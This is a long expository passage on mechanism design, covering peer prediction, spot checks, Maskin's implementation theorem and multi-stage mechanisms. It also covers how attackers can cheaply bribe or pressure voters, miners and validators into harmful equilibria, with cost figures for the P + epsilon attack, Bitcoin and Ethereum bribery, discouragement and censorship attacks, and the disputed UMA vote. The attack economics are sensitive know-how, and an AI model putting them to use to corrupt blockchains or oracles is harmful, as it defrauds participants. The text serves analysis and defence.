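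The teacher can pay students for agreeing with the assistant on the essays the assistant grades, and either pay a fixed amount or use peer prediction for the rest. Gao and colleagues compared how often the assistant has to grade under each scheme. Their theorem applies if, with free effort and no assistant, students would earn more by all reporting the useless feature than by all being honest. In that case, the peer scheme needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as the fixed-pay scheme needs to make honesty a dominant strategy, which is a stronger guarantee.

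The proof considers the two ways to stop the lazy equilibrium from giving students more than honesty does. The first is to remove the equilibrium. A student who deviates from it alone loses the reward for agreeing with everyone else, so persuading that student takes more checks than persuading a student who gets a fixed reward. The second is to lower the equilibrium's reward below that of honesty, but the checks must first cancel the advantage it has without them.

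In the mixed scheme, honesty pays more than "always fine" when 9 > 10 − 2s, or s > 1/2. Fixed pay has the same threshold, but in the mixed scheme "always fine" remains an equilibrium until s reaches 3/4. The two thresholds of 1/2 match only because honest inspectors always agree. If each inspector's check were wrong 5% of the time, two honest inspectors would agree on only 90.5% of items. The factory would then have to examine about 80% of items to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium in the mixed scheme, compared with 67% to make it dominant under fixed pay.

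Gao and colleagues showed that the theorem covers the payment rules in 12 earlier papers, including Correlated Agreement, under mild extra conditions. They also proved that no rule can guarantee that honesty pays best if it uses neither the truth nor the signals' probabilities, because such a rule can't separate the signal the designer wants from a useless one that people share. This result doesn't apply to the fine for unanimity in the restaurant example, because its designer knows the probabilities. Fixed pay with spot checks also has some practical support, since two of the researchers had used it to run peer grading in a large class over three years.

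*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the theorem's conclusion is too broad. It measures a peer-prediction rule by the share of tasks that a spot-checking scheme would have to check to motivate people equally well. In simulations with 50 workers and four possible answers, simple agreement payments did better than checking 60% of tasks when the aim was a fairly high level of effort. Correlated Agreement was equivalent to checking slightly less than 50%.

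They trace the disagreement to three assumptions by Gao and colleagues.

- Payments add up task by task. Xu and colleagues rank workers by their total scores and pay by rank, which can motivate people more cheaply.
- The size of the payments is fixed. With larger payments, as in the factory's case, a designer can make do with very few checks.
- People who make no effort all see exactly the same useless signal.

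The third assumption matters most. The second objection is valid, because the minimum share of checks is a poor measure when a designer can vary the payments, but larger payments help plain spot checks at least as much as they help peer prediction. Peer prediction looks good in the simulations because lazy workers answer more randomly and so rarely agree, and because every worker reports what they saw. The factory's inspectors can agree perfectly without looking, so the theorem is the better guide for them. Xu and colleagues concede that easily observed shared signals are common and remain a serious problem. They give the example of people rating a language model's answers, who can judge much more easily whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

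### Paying one player to go first

Spot checks can make each player's best choice independent of what the others do. Doing this for one player is often enough, because the rest then have a reason to follow.

Suppose a project succeeds with probability 20% if neither of two engineers works hard, 40% if one does and 90% if both do. To each engineer, working hard is as bad as losing 10 in pay. The company can't see who worked hard, so it pays bonuses only if the project succeeds. With a bonus of 21 each, it is an equilibrium for both to work hard, because an engineer whose colleague works hard gets 0.9 × 21 − 10 = 8.9 on average by working hard and 0.4 × 21 = 8.4 by slacking. But if the colleague slacks, working hard gives −1.6 and slacking gives 4.2, so it is also an equilibrium for both to slack.

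Now suppose the company pays the first engineer 51 and the second 21. If the second slacks, the first gets 0.4 × 51 − 10 = 10.4 by working and 10.2 by slacking. If the second works, the advantage of working is much larger for the first. The first engineer therefore works whatever the second does. The second can predict this and works too, so only the good equilibrium remains.

| Bonuses for success | Equilibria in fixed strategies | Average bonus bill if both work |
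|---|---|---|
| 21 and 21 | Both work, both slack | 37.8 |
| 51 and 21 | Both work | 64.8 |
| 51 and 51 | Both work | 91.8 |

Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that when each person's effort makes the others' effort more valuable, the cheapest set of bonuses that leaves only the good equilibrium pays identical people different amounts. Ilya Segal had earlier studied a related strategy, called divide and conquer, for contracting with several people whose gains depend on one another's decisions.

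The same approach is much cheaper than a general pay rise for the 100 blockchain operators in the earlier example. Raising everyone's basic payment by 2.1 a day removed the equilibrium with a stalled ledger, but it cost 168 a day for the 80 operators who end up online. The designer could instead let the ten operators with the lowest costs join unaided and then subsidize others one at a time. The next operator would earn 2 and has costs of 4, so a subsidy of 2 is enough. The one after that would earn 2.1 and needs 1.9, and so on down to 0.1. These 20 subsidies bring in the group with costs of 4. Another 20 of the same sizes bring in the first members of the group with costs of 6, and the rest of that group then joins unaided. The total is about 42 a day, plus a tiny amount to break ties.

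The savings make the scheme less fair, because operators with identical costs receive subsidies ranging from 0 to 2 a day. The designer also has to know the costs and convince the later operators that the earlier ones will join. The subsidies are a continuing expense, whereas deposit insurance costs nothing if the promise alone prevents the run.

Peer grading can use a similar hierarchy. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and others that rewards students at the top of a tree based on how their grades compare with trusted grades, and students below based on how theirs compare with fellow students' grades. If the top students have enough reason to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium throughout the tree. The scheme requires all students to know their level.

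### Maskin's theorem

A designer with no access to the truth must rely on the players' messages alone. Whether these are enough depends on how the players' preferences vary with the facts. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) explains the central result, which he proved in 1977.

The first condition is monotonicity. Suppose an outcome is right in one situation, and the situation changes without the outcome falling in anyone's ranking relative to any alternative. Monotonicity requires that the outcome still be right. In symbols, let F(θ) be the set of right outcomes in situation θ and L_i(a, θ) the set of outcomes that player i likes no more than a. Then F is monotonic if

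a ∈ F(θ) and L_i(a, θ) ⊆ L_i(a, θ′) for every i together imply a ∈ F(θ′).

Full implementation requires this condition. If a is an equilibrium outcome in θ, no player can get an outcome they prefer to a by changing their message. If a has not fallen in anyone's ranking in θ′, this is still true there, so the same messages are an equilibrium in θ′. Since full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome to be right, a must be right in θ′ too.

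This explains why the factory needs spot checks. The inspectors care about money and effort, and an item's condition affects neither once they have looked at it. Their preferences are the same for faulty and good items, so any messages that are an equilibrium for a faulty item are also an equilibrium for a good one. No pay rule based only on their reports can therefore make honesty the only equilibrium. The factory could instead make the inspectors' pay depend on the item's actual condition, for example by charging them for items that customers return, but this amounts to letting customers do the spot checks.

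The second condition, no veto power, requires an outcome to be right whenever all players, or all but one, rank it first. With three or more players, the two conditions together guarantee that a suitable mechanism exists. No veto power holds automatically when the players are dividing goods and each wants as much as possible, because no two of them can have the same favourite outcome.

### How the mechanism destroys a shared lie

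In Maskin's example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for its consumers, who know whether they care more about the present (state 1) or the future (state 2). The authority doesn't know which state holds, but it wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Maskin's version has only two consumers, Alice and Bob. Adding a third, Carol, shows how the general mechanism works.

| | Ranking in state 1 | Ranking in state 2 |
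|---|---|---|
| Alice | Gas, oil, coal, nuclear | Nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | Nuclear, oil, coal, gas | Oil, gas, coal, nuclear |
| Carol | Coal, gas, oil, nuclear | Coal, gas, oil, nuclear |
| Right choice | Oil | Gas |

In the version that Maskin and Sjostrom present, each consumer names a state, a fuel and a number from 1 to 3. Three rules determine the outcome.

1. If all three name the same state and the fuel that is right for it, they get that fuel.
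2. If exactly one of them dissents, the dissenter gets the fuel they name, but only if they would like it no more than the agreed fuel in the state that the others named. Otherwise the agreed fuel stands.
3. In all other cases, the sum of the three numbers picks a winner, who gets the fuel they name.

Suppose the true state is 2, but all three say "state 1, oil". Alice can object by naming nuclear power. She would rank it below oil in state 1, so she gets it under the second rule, and in the true state it is her favourite. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium. If the state were 1, the same objection would get Alice her least preferred fuel, so she would not make it. Monotonicity guarantees that for every harmful lie, somebody would gain by objecting as Alice does.

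Alice's objection doesn't lead to a stable outcome either, because Bob now faces his least preferred fuel. He can name something different from both of the others, which triggers the third rule, and then pick whichever number makes him the winner and gets him oil. Since anybody can win by changing a number, a disagreement is stable only if at least two of the three already have their favourite. In that case, the no-veto-power condition guarantees that the outcome is right anyway.

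### The trouble with naming numbers

In Maskin's original mechanism, players can name any whole number and the highest wins. (Ties go to the player listed first, according to *On amending the Maskin's sufficiency theorem by using complex numbers* (2010).) Disagreement is then unstable because every loser wants to name a higher number than the winner, who would then want to go higher still. The mechanism removes unwanted equilibria by creating a contest where no choice is ever best, and theory does not predict what people would do in it. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux call these devices "unappealing" and note that the general results on full implementation depend on them.

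Limiting the numbers to 1, 2 and 3 gives players a best choice but allows a harmful equilibrium in which they choose numbers at random. Suppose the true state is 2, and everyone names that state, their favourite fuel and a random number. Each then wins a third of the time whatever number they pick. If they value their first to fourth choices at 3, 2, 1 and 0, each expects a payoff of 4/3, and nobody can get more by changing their message. This is an equilibrium in which the authority never chooses gas, the right fuel. Maskin and Sjostrom's proof doesn't rule it out because it covers only equilibria in which players don't randomise.

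A designer with one particular problem can often find something simpler. For Alice and Bob alone, Maskin gives a mechanism with two choices each.

| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses top | Oil | Coal |
| Alice chooses bottom | Nuclear | Gas |

Each state has exactly one equilibrium. In state 1, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, and Alice then prefers top, so they get oil. In state 2, Alice does better with bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob then prefers right, so they get gas.

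Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, propose a general mechanism that doesn't use number contests. Players report the state twice, and a player's report about their own preferences can automatically challenge another player's report of the state. Players whose reports are challenged pay a large fine, but nobody is fined in equilibrium. The mechanism fully implements any monotonic goal, even in correlated equilibrium, which is broader than Nash equilibrium because it lets players coordinate on random signals. Simple learning rules lead players to such equilibria, and in simulations a buyer and a seller who adjusted their choices based on past regrets reached the intended outcome. The mechanism requires that the players know the state and that the designer can charge them money.

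Even these mechanisms can't achieve goals that aren't monotonic, such as choosing the candidate with the most first-place votes. Maskin and Sjostrom show that if voters can rank three or more candidates in any order and each candidate can win, the only monotonic way of always choosing a single winner is to let one voter decide.

### Moves in sequence

John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that mechanisms with several stages can implement many goals that are not monotonic. These mechanisms rely on subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes empty threats.

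Suppose a buyer and a seller both know whether a machine is high quality, worth 14 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 10. The machine is worth nothing to the seller. The buyer and seller want the price to be 12 if quality is high and 8 if it is low, but a court can't tell which it is. This goal isn't monotonic. A sale at 8 is right when quality is low, and it doesn't fall in anyone's ranking when quality is high, so monotonicity would require 8 to be the right price for a high-quality machine too, but they want 12.

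1. The buyer declares the quality. If the buyer says "high", the sale takes place at 12.
2. If the buyer says "low", the seller can accept 8 or challenge. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 10.
3. After a challenge, the buyer can buy the machine for 13. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the fine as well as the 13. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale and the seller must also pay a fine of 10 to an outsider.

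An analyst solves this game backward from the last stage, where the buyer would pay 13 for a high-quality machine but not for a low-quality one. A seller therefore gets 23 instead of 8 by challenging a false "low", but loses 10 by challenging a true one. Sellers should challenge only lies, so a buyer who lies about a high-quality machine gets 14 − 13 − 10 = −9 instead of the 2 from being honest. Honesty is the only subgame-perfect outcome. In another Nash equilibrium, the buyer lies and threatens to refuse at the last stage, but this threat isn't credible because refusing would cost the buyer 1.

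The result depends on each side being certain of what the other knows. Suppose both qualities are equally likely and each side has a tiny, equal chance of misjudging the machine. If buyers were always honest, "low" would mean that the buyer saw low quality. A seller who saw high quality would conclude that one of them was mistaken, so the machine would be worth 12 on average. The buyer would not pay 13 for it, and a challenge would cost the seller 10. The seller would therefore accept 8, which gives buyers who saw high quality a reason to lie, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium, however rare the mistakes are. In 2012 Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proved more generally that, for any multi-stage mechanism that implements a non-monotonic goal, some arbitrarily small doubts of this kind create a bad equilibrium.

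Laboratory tests have found problems even without such doubts. Aghion, Ernst Fehr and colleagues found that even when both sides knew the machine's value, many buyers lied because they expected their partners not to act rationally. Lies became more frequent and persistent when the researchers added a little uncertainty. Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening found that the fines provoked retaliation. In the example, a buyer who resents a justified challenge can refuse to pay 13, which costs the buyer only 1 but leaves the seller with −10 instead of 23. Sellers who fear this have good reason not to challenge. Fehr and colleagues then designed a mechanism that accounted for the desire for revenge, and honesty rates were high.

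The mechanism is also vulnerable to renegotiation. If the buyer refuses a high-quality machine, a sale worth 14 is lost, so both sides would gain by ignoring the contract and trading anyway. Maskin and Sjostrom warn that mechanisms that depend on such wasteful outcomes stop working if players expect to renegotiate them.

### Computing the cheapest subsidies

When a mechanism is too irregular for any of these constructions, a designer can use a program to search for payments that repair it. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) calls this equilibrium design. The designer states a requirement in the same formal language that EVE uses and has a budget for rewards. The program can add a reward for any player in any state of the system, and each player tries to maximize its average reward over an endless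 game.

In their example, two robots carry parcels back and forth between opposite corners of a small grid. A robot loses 1 for each step and gains 3 for each delivery. The shortest trip takes two steps, with rewards of −1 and then 2, or 1/2 per step on average. Each robot is indifferent between two shortest routes through the middle, so in some equilibria the robots repeatedly meet in the same square. The designer adds 1 to the first robot's reward for completing a delivery through one of the middle squares. That robot then averages 1 per step on that route and 1/2 on the other, so it settles on that route in every equilibrium. A similar reward steers the second robot through the other middle square, and the repeated meetings disappear.

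The designer can ask for at least one equilibrium that meets the requirement, or can also ask that every equilibrium meet it. Only the second version removes harmful equilibria. To solve the first, the algorithm picks a reward scheme within the budget and looks for an equilibrium that meets the requirement. It uses the same approach as EVE, but with average rewards instead of goals. For the second version, it must also show that no equilibrium violates the requirement.

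The number of possible schemes grows quickly with the budget. With 2 players and 10 states, there are 53,130 schemes for a budget of 5 and about 30 million for a budget of 10. Both versions can be solved with reasonable memory, though perhaps not in reasonable time. For a restricted class of requirements, such as "if requests keep arriving, deliveries keep happening", the first version is NP-complete and the second is probably harder.

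The cheapest scheme in this sense may not be the cheapest in practice, because Gutierrez and colleagues count each reward against the budget once, but the robots collect theirs on every trip, forever. The method also assumes that the designer knows every player's payoffs exactly. If the first robot's payoff from its new route were more than 1 per trip lower than the designer thought, the robot would go back to the other route, and the two robots could start meeting again.

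## How one player can push the others into a harmful equilibrium

The inspectors' risk table listed "always faulty" as unlikely, on the assumption that nobody was paying the inspectors to reach a particular equilibrium. But a scrap dealer who buys the factory's rejects might want to pay them to call every item faulty. When somebody gains from a harmful equilibrium, a reviewer should estimate what it would cost that person to bring it about, which is sometimes nothing. If the cost is less than the gain, the equilibrium is a serious risk even if players would almost never reach it by themselves.

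### The P + epsilon attack

Programs on a blockchain can't observe the outside world, so some rely on voters to report facts such as who won an election. SchellingCoin, an early proposal of this kind, pays each voter a reward P for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise, much like the factory's pay rule. Honest voting is an equilibrium because each voter expects the others to be honest. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a way to break this equilibrium, an idea he credits to Andrew Miller.

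Suppose the true answer is "no" and an attacker wants the vote to end in "yes". The attacker promises to pay everyone who votes "yes" P + ε, slightly more than the reward P, but only if "no" wins. With P = 10 and ε = 1, a voter faces these payoffs.

| | Vote "no" (true) | Vote "yes" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes "no" | 10 | 11 (0 without the pledge) |
| Majority votes "yes" | 0 | 10 |

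Voting "yes" is now better whichever side wins, so everyone votes "yes", "yes" wins, and the attacker owes nothing. A voter who is certain that the attack will fail has just as much reason to join as one who expects it to succeed, because the attacker bears the risk of failure.

The attacker does need money in reserve. With 99 voters, at most 49 can end up in the minority, so the pledge could cost up to 49 × 11 = 539.

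The voters could try to exploit the attacker instead. If 50 of them voted "no" and 49 voted "yes", they would earn 1,039 in total, compared with 990 if they all voted the same way. Each voter could aim for this split by voting "yes" with a probability just under half. Buterin argues that this plan would fail, because anyone who gains by voting "yes" slightly more often gains even more by always doing so.

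Bitcoin has the same weakness. When its ledger splits into two branches, miners earn the reward for a block, 25 BTC in 2015, only if their branch wins. An attacker who wants to spend the same coins twice by replacing recent blocks can promise miners 25.01 BTC for every block they add to the new branch, payable only if that branch loses. Buterin concluded that Bitcoin's design has almost no margin of security in theory, but noted that it had survived in practice, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic to make attackers unsure of success.

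### A pledge to the two inspectors

The factory's production manager, whose bonus depends on shipments, could use the same method. Suppose the manager promises to pay 10.5 to any inspector who says "fine" about an item when the other says "faulty". The table shows the average payoffs for the inspector in the row.

| | Other checks and reports truly | Other always says "fine" | Other always says "faulty" | Other checks and reports the opposite |
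|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and report truly | 9 | 7 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Always say "fine" | 10.1 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Always say "faulty" | 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Check and report the opposite | 1.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 9 |

Always saying "fine" is now a dominant strategy. On any item, "fine" earns 10 if the colleague agrees and 10.5 if not, while "faulty" earns at most 10, so checking the item would never change an inspector's best report. Once both inspectors say "fine" about everything, the manager pays nothing and the factory loses 20 per item. If one inspector stayed honest, the manager would owe the other 2.1 per item on average.

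A pledge of just over 5 is enough to stop honest inspection from being an equilibrium, because saying "fine" beside an honest colleague pays 8 plus a fifth of the pledge. The shipping bonus in the earlier example had the same threshold, but a bonus of that size would cost more than 10 per item once both inspectors always said "fine", whereas the pledge would cost nothing. With the smaller pledge, "always faulty" remains an equilibrium, so only a pledge above 10 guarantees the manager's result.

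The scrap dealer can reverse the offer and promise 10.5 to whoever says "faulty" while the other says "fine". Always saying "faulty" then becomes the dominant strategy, and the factory loses 24 per item. An outsider can't force reversed reports this way, just as the factory can't force honest ones with payments that depend only on the reports. A reviewer who knows of a scrap dealer should therefore raise the rating of "always faulty" but leave the rating of reversed reporting unchanged.

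### When the pledge fails

The voters must believe that the attacker will pay after losing, when the attacker no longer gains anything by paying. Buterin suggests that the attacker could rely on reputation, a trusted escrow agent or an Ethereum contract, a program that holds the money and pays it out automatically. The production manager would find it harder to make a promise believable, since an inspector could hardly sue over an unpaid bribe.

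Someone who would lose from the false result could also make a rival pledge. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that the winner of such a contest pays nothing while the loser may owe money to almost half the voters. Suppose the attacker pledges 12 to "yes" voters if "yes" loses, and a defender pledges 11 to "no" voters if "no" loses. Voters now do best on the losing side, so they have to guess which side that will be. They are indifferent when "yes" wins with probability 2/3, since either vote is then worth 10.67 on average. At that probability, the attacker has a one in three chance of owing 12 to as many as 49 people, or 588 in total. The attack is no longer free, and the attacker may not know how rich the defender is. But the defender faces the same kind of risk, and if the harm from the false result is spread over thousands of people,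 perhaps no one will be willing to take it.

One possible precedent, mentioned in a reply to the post, is the American takeover battle between Unocal and Mesa Petroleum, in which both sides apparently made shareholders conditional offers of this kind.

The attack may also fail if voters care about the result. DanielVarga (2015), in the LessWrong discussion *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, describes a version in which a successful attack lowers every voter's payoff by 1. If the other 98 votes split evenly, a truthful vote defeats the attack and earns 10, while a false one earns 9. Voting falsely is therefore not strictly dominant, and there is an equilibrium in which 50 people vote truthfully and 49 vote falsely. Buterin replied that such a finely balanced equilibrium could not last among many confused and imperfect players, and that a single voter in a large group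 hardly ever decides the result.

The arithmetic mostly supports Buterin. If each of the other 98 voters is equally likely to vote either way, they split evenly about 8% of the time. With a reward of 10 and a pledge of 11, a voter would vote truthfully only if they stood to lose more than about 63 from a false result. With 9,999 voters, that loss would have to exceed about 680.

In a group of two, outside stakes matter more, because either inspector can get an item scrapped. Suppose each inspector loses 20 whenever a faulty item ships. If the colleague always says "fine", checking still pays 7, but saying "fine" now pays 10 − 4 = 6, so the manager's pledge no longer makes both inspectors stop checking. They won't both check either, because an inspector with an honest colleague still earns more by saying "fine". In equilibrium, one inspector checks, the other says "fine" and collects 2.1 per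 item from the manager, and no faulty item ships.

### Paying only the first few

An attacker can also use ordinary bribes, which are cheap when each person who switches gives the others a reason to follow. In the factory with ten inspectors, the attacker only has to bribe three to stop checking. The first needs slightly more than 1 per report, the amount an inspector gains by checking when all the colleagues are honest. The second then needs 0.56 and the third 0.11. After that, the other seven do better by reporting "fine", and the attacker can stop paying.

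An attacker can push the 100 blockchain operators in the earlier example into a harmful equilibrium in the same way. Eighty are online, including 50 who each earn 8.9 a day and have costs of 6. The attacker pays one of these 50 slightly more than 2.9 to leave. That lowers everyone else's earnings by 0.1, so the next will leave for slightly more than 2.8, and so on. After 30 have left, the rest of the 50 would earn 5.9, less than their costs, so they leave without being paid. The 20 operators with costs of 4 would then earn 3.9, so they leave too. The ledger stalls with only ten operators online.

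The bribes total about 43.5 a day, and operators who foresaw the collapse would accept less. The attacker can stop paying once the others have left, because none of them gains by returning alone. The subsidies that would stop the stalled ledger from being an equilibrium cost the designer about 42 a day for as long as the blockchain runs.

### Bribing many small miners

Buterin's Bitcoin example leaves out the future income miners may lose if a successful attack ruins the currency. The economist Eric Budish put the price of an attack at the full amount of that loss. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that an attacker can pay far less if the miners are small.

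Suppose 100 miners each have 1% of the computing power, and each expects future income worth 1,000, which a successful attack would destroy. Fully compensating them would cost the attacker 100,000. But one miner's refusal to take part usually wouldn't save the currency. If one miner's help raises the chance of success by one percentage point, that miner loses 10 on average by helping, so a payment just above 10 is enough. The attacker can then pay all 100 miners about 1,000 in total, because most of the harm each miner does falls on the other 99.

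Newman's formula for the payment to a miner with a share s of the computing power is

(T + f × v) × s × R,

where T is the length of the attack in blocks, R is the reward per block, v is the value of all future mining measured in block rewards, and f is the most that the miner's help can raise the chance of success. Full compensation corresponds to f = 1. If miners are sure that the attack will succeed whatever they do, f is zero and the attacker only has to replace the income they lose during the attack.

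In a refined version, the attacker pays for each block that a miner adds to the new branch. The payment covers the lost block reward and the resulting drop in the miner's expected future income. The compensation for future income is highest while the attack's outcome is uncertain and falls to almost nothing once success is nearly certain. With these payments, joining the attack at every block is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium for miners below a chosen size.

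Newman applied this to an attack on Bitcoin that rewrites about a day of transactions. Newman assumes that 60% of the computing power belongs to miners small enough to accept the attacker's offer, each with at most 5%, and that a collapse would cost miners about three years of income. Under these assumptions, the attack almost always succeeds at an expected cost of about 12,200 BTC ($310 million at the time), while fully compensating miners would cost about 1 million BTC. An attacker could recover the money by betting on a fall in Bitcoin's price.

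The expected cost leaves out a serious obstacle, which is that miners would have to believe the attacker could cover the worst case, where payments could reach the equivalent of 2.35 million BTC in another currency. Newman also expects prosecution to deter most people within reach of the law. The estimate depends on who controls the computing power. Mining pools, which combine many miners, may not make bribery more expensive, because an operator who keeps 1% of a pool's profits bears only 1% of its losses and so is as cheap to bribe as a much smaller miner.

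### Paying validators to leave

Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who each deposit 32 ETH, the blockchain's currency, and vote on blocks. Validators who vote for conflicting blocks lose some of their deposit, so Newman expects that an attacker would have to compensate them almost fully for short attacks like those just described. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025), Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues look for bribes that don't require any punishable act.

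One of their contracts pays validators to resign, which raises the briber's share of the votes. Their example starts from Ethereum's largest group of validators, which has 23.9%. To reach a third, the level at which a group can threaten to stop the ledger, it would need about 318,000 of the other validators to leave. (The paper prints a total of 123,611 validators, fewer than the number of departures. Its results fit a total of 1,123,611.)

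A validator will resign if it is paid the value of the income it gives up. With fewer validators, each one that stays would earn about 1.48 ETH a year, up from 1.19. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues count nine years of this income and discount it at 8% a year, which makes it worth 6.25 times the yearly amount, or 9.23 ETH.

At that price, the departures would cost the briber about 2.9 million ETH, roughly $13 billion when the paper was written. The briber's own validators would earn more, but that would recover only about a sixth of the cost. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that the briber would need another 250,000 ETH a year from outside, for example from disrupting Ethereum or attracting the released deposits to its own business.

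The attack costs so much because each departure gives the remaining validators a reason to stay, the opposite of what happens in the operators' example. The estimate also assumes that validators who take the bribe don't return, but they could deposit the 32 ETH again from a new account and rejoin.

Changing a single block is much cheaper. Suppose the briber is due to propose two blocks in a row and wants to erase the honest block before them. A second contract pays validators to vote for the briber's branch. If the briber has 20% of the votes and half the other validators accept bribes, the briber's branch has a weight of 1.0, including a bonus of 0.4 for a punctual proposal, and the honest branch has 0.8. Each vote earns so little that replacing the rewards the bribed validators lose costs less than 0.09 ETH in total, about $334. All validators' deposits together were worth about $115 billion,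 but they don't make this attack expensive because it doesn't put them at risk.

### Driving competitors out

An attacker can also drive others out of a mechanism by making participation unprofitable. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) starts with a blockchain that divides a fixed reward among its validators. An attacker who controls just over half of the validators ignores all messages from the rest, who earn nothing and leave. The attacker's share of the reward then rises from about half to all. The attacker can also withdraw most of its own validators and keep control with very little money at stake.

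A designer can make silencing other validators costly by paying everyone less when fewer validators sign. Suppose 100 validators earn 10 each when all of them sign, but only 9 each when 90 do. An attacker who controls 50 validators and silences ten others loses 50. The ten silenced validators lose 100 in total, and the remaining 40 lose 1 each. Buterin calls the ratio of the others' losses to the attacker's loss the griefing factor, which is 140/50 = 2.8 here.

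The attack can still be profitable, because some of the victims leave and the pay of everyone who stays goes up. Let the reward per validator be proportional to N^(−p), where N is the number of validators, and let the number of people willing to validate grow as the k-th power of the reward. In Buterin's approximation, the attack is profitable if

p/(k + p) > 1/g,

where g is the griefing factor. With a fixed total reward (p = 1) and k = 1, everyone recovers half of the victims' average loss. That is 1.4 per validator in the example, more than the 1 that the attacker lost. If the reward falls only with the square root of the number of validators (p = 1/2), the recovery is 0.93 and the attacker makes a small loss.

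If the attacker drives everyone else out, the attack no longer costs anything because there is nobody left to silence. The damage can also outlast the attack. If someone cut the operators' earnings by 3 a day, the 50 with costs of 6 would leave and the 20 with costs of 4 would follow. Restoring the original pay would not bring them back, because the stalled ledger is itself an equilibrium.

### Recruiting a group in public

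Buterin's attacker already controls half the validators. *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) shows how someone without that much power could openly recruit others. The initiator publishes a contract inviting other participants to join and declare their voting power. Once the group is large enough to run the blockchain alone, it stops accepting members, and those inside ignore everyone else and share all the rewards.

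Suppose 100 equal participants each earn 1% of the rewards, and the group closes at 80 members. Each member then earns 1.25% and the other 20 participants earn nothing. If everyone else applies, a participant who doesn't apply is certain to be excluded, while one who does has about an 80% chance of a place. Everyone applying is therefore an equilibrium, even though the average applicant expects 80% of 1.25%, the same 1% as before. Only the initiator, who has a guaranteed place, is sure to gain.

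In this example, everyone ignoring the invitation is also an equilibrium, because one applicant can't form a group. But applying never leaves a participant worse off than not applying, whatever the others do. The threat of exclusion therefore works like the P + epsilon pledge, but the initiator doesn't need a reserve.

Yeo and Zhang prove that applying and truthfully declaring one's power is an equilibrium, assuming that the currency keeps its value as long as the group excludes too few people to be noticed, and that nobody can know or control the order in which participants respond. They give several reasons why nobody has seen such an attack: participants may not be fully rational, a few false declarations could destroy trust in the group, and the contract would be public evidence against its author. But the exclusion of only a few participants could be mistaken for network trouble, so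 the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attack has happened.

### A disputed vote on Ukraine's minerals

Polymarket, a betting site, lets people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. It refers disputed results to UMA, a service whose token holders vote in proportion to their tokens and earn rewards for siding with the final result. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) explain in *SoK* that such votes usually work because the truth is the obvious answer to agree on. But if a large holder visibly backs a false answer early, others may be afraid to vote for the truth.

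One example is a market with about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to an American minerals deal before April 2025. According to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025), the implied chance of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25. The market paid out on "yes" although Ukraine had not officially agreed. Anyone who had bought at 9 cents received about eleven times their money.

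CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reported suspicions that a large UMA holder had manipulated the vote, which Polymarket defended. Polymarket called the episode unprecedented but, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, did not compensate the losers. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the result as a security failure because public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed.

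The reports don't establish that one holder swayed the others. ForkLog repeated a claim from social media that one holder cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* page names a single wallet with over 1.3 million tokens and says nobody seemed to have made much money. Rahman and colleagues' figures suggest an answer needs about 65% of the votes to pass. If the holder had 25%, "yes" needed another 40 of the remaining 75 percentage points, so more than half of the other votes must also have been for "yes". Those voters may have followed the holder to protect their rewards, or they may have read the market's rules differently. The case fits the theory but doesn't prove it, and none of these accounts describes a conditional pledge.

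Later reporting describes conditions that could allow such a push. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine holders controlled half of UMA's voting power. Barron's (2026) found that one market seemed to move after a holder with about 10% of the votes announced a "yes" vote in an online chat.

Many voters also have a stake in the result. Barron's examined 50 randomly chosen disputes and found voters with active bets on the outcome in 36 of them. According to The Defiant (2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation found a voter with a financial stake in only about one dispute in five. Even the lower figure means a reviewer can't assume that UMA's voters care only about the voting reward.

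## Defences against bribes, coalitions and large players

Bribes can be cheap when no single player's refusal changes the result. A designer can make players forfeit money for taking a bribe, make their votes harder to buy, or enlarge the group an attacker must recruit. How well these defences work depends partly on when the attacker has to pay.

### Bribes for obeying and bribes for success

*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) studies bribes to validators for signing two conflicting blocks. If validators with at least a third of the votes do so, the attack succeeds and the price of the blockchain's currency falls. The briber pays a guided bribe to every validator who signs both blocks, but pays an effective bribe only if the attack succeeds.

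Suppose 100 validators have one vote each, so 34 can carry out the attack. Each has coins and expected rewards worth 1,000, which would fall to 400 after a successful attack. The attacker offers 50 in dollars. The table shows one validator's payoff.

| What the other 99 do | Refuse | Accept a guided bribe | Accept an effective bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refuse | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| 33 accept | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |
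| All accept | 400 | 450 | 450 |

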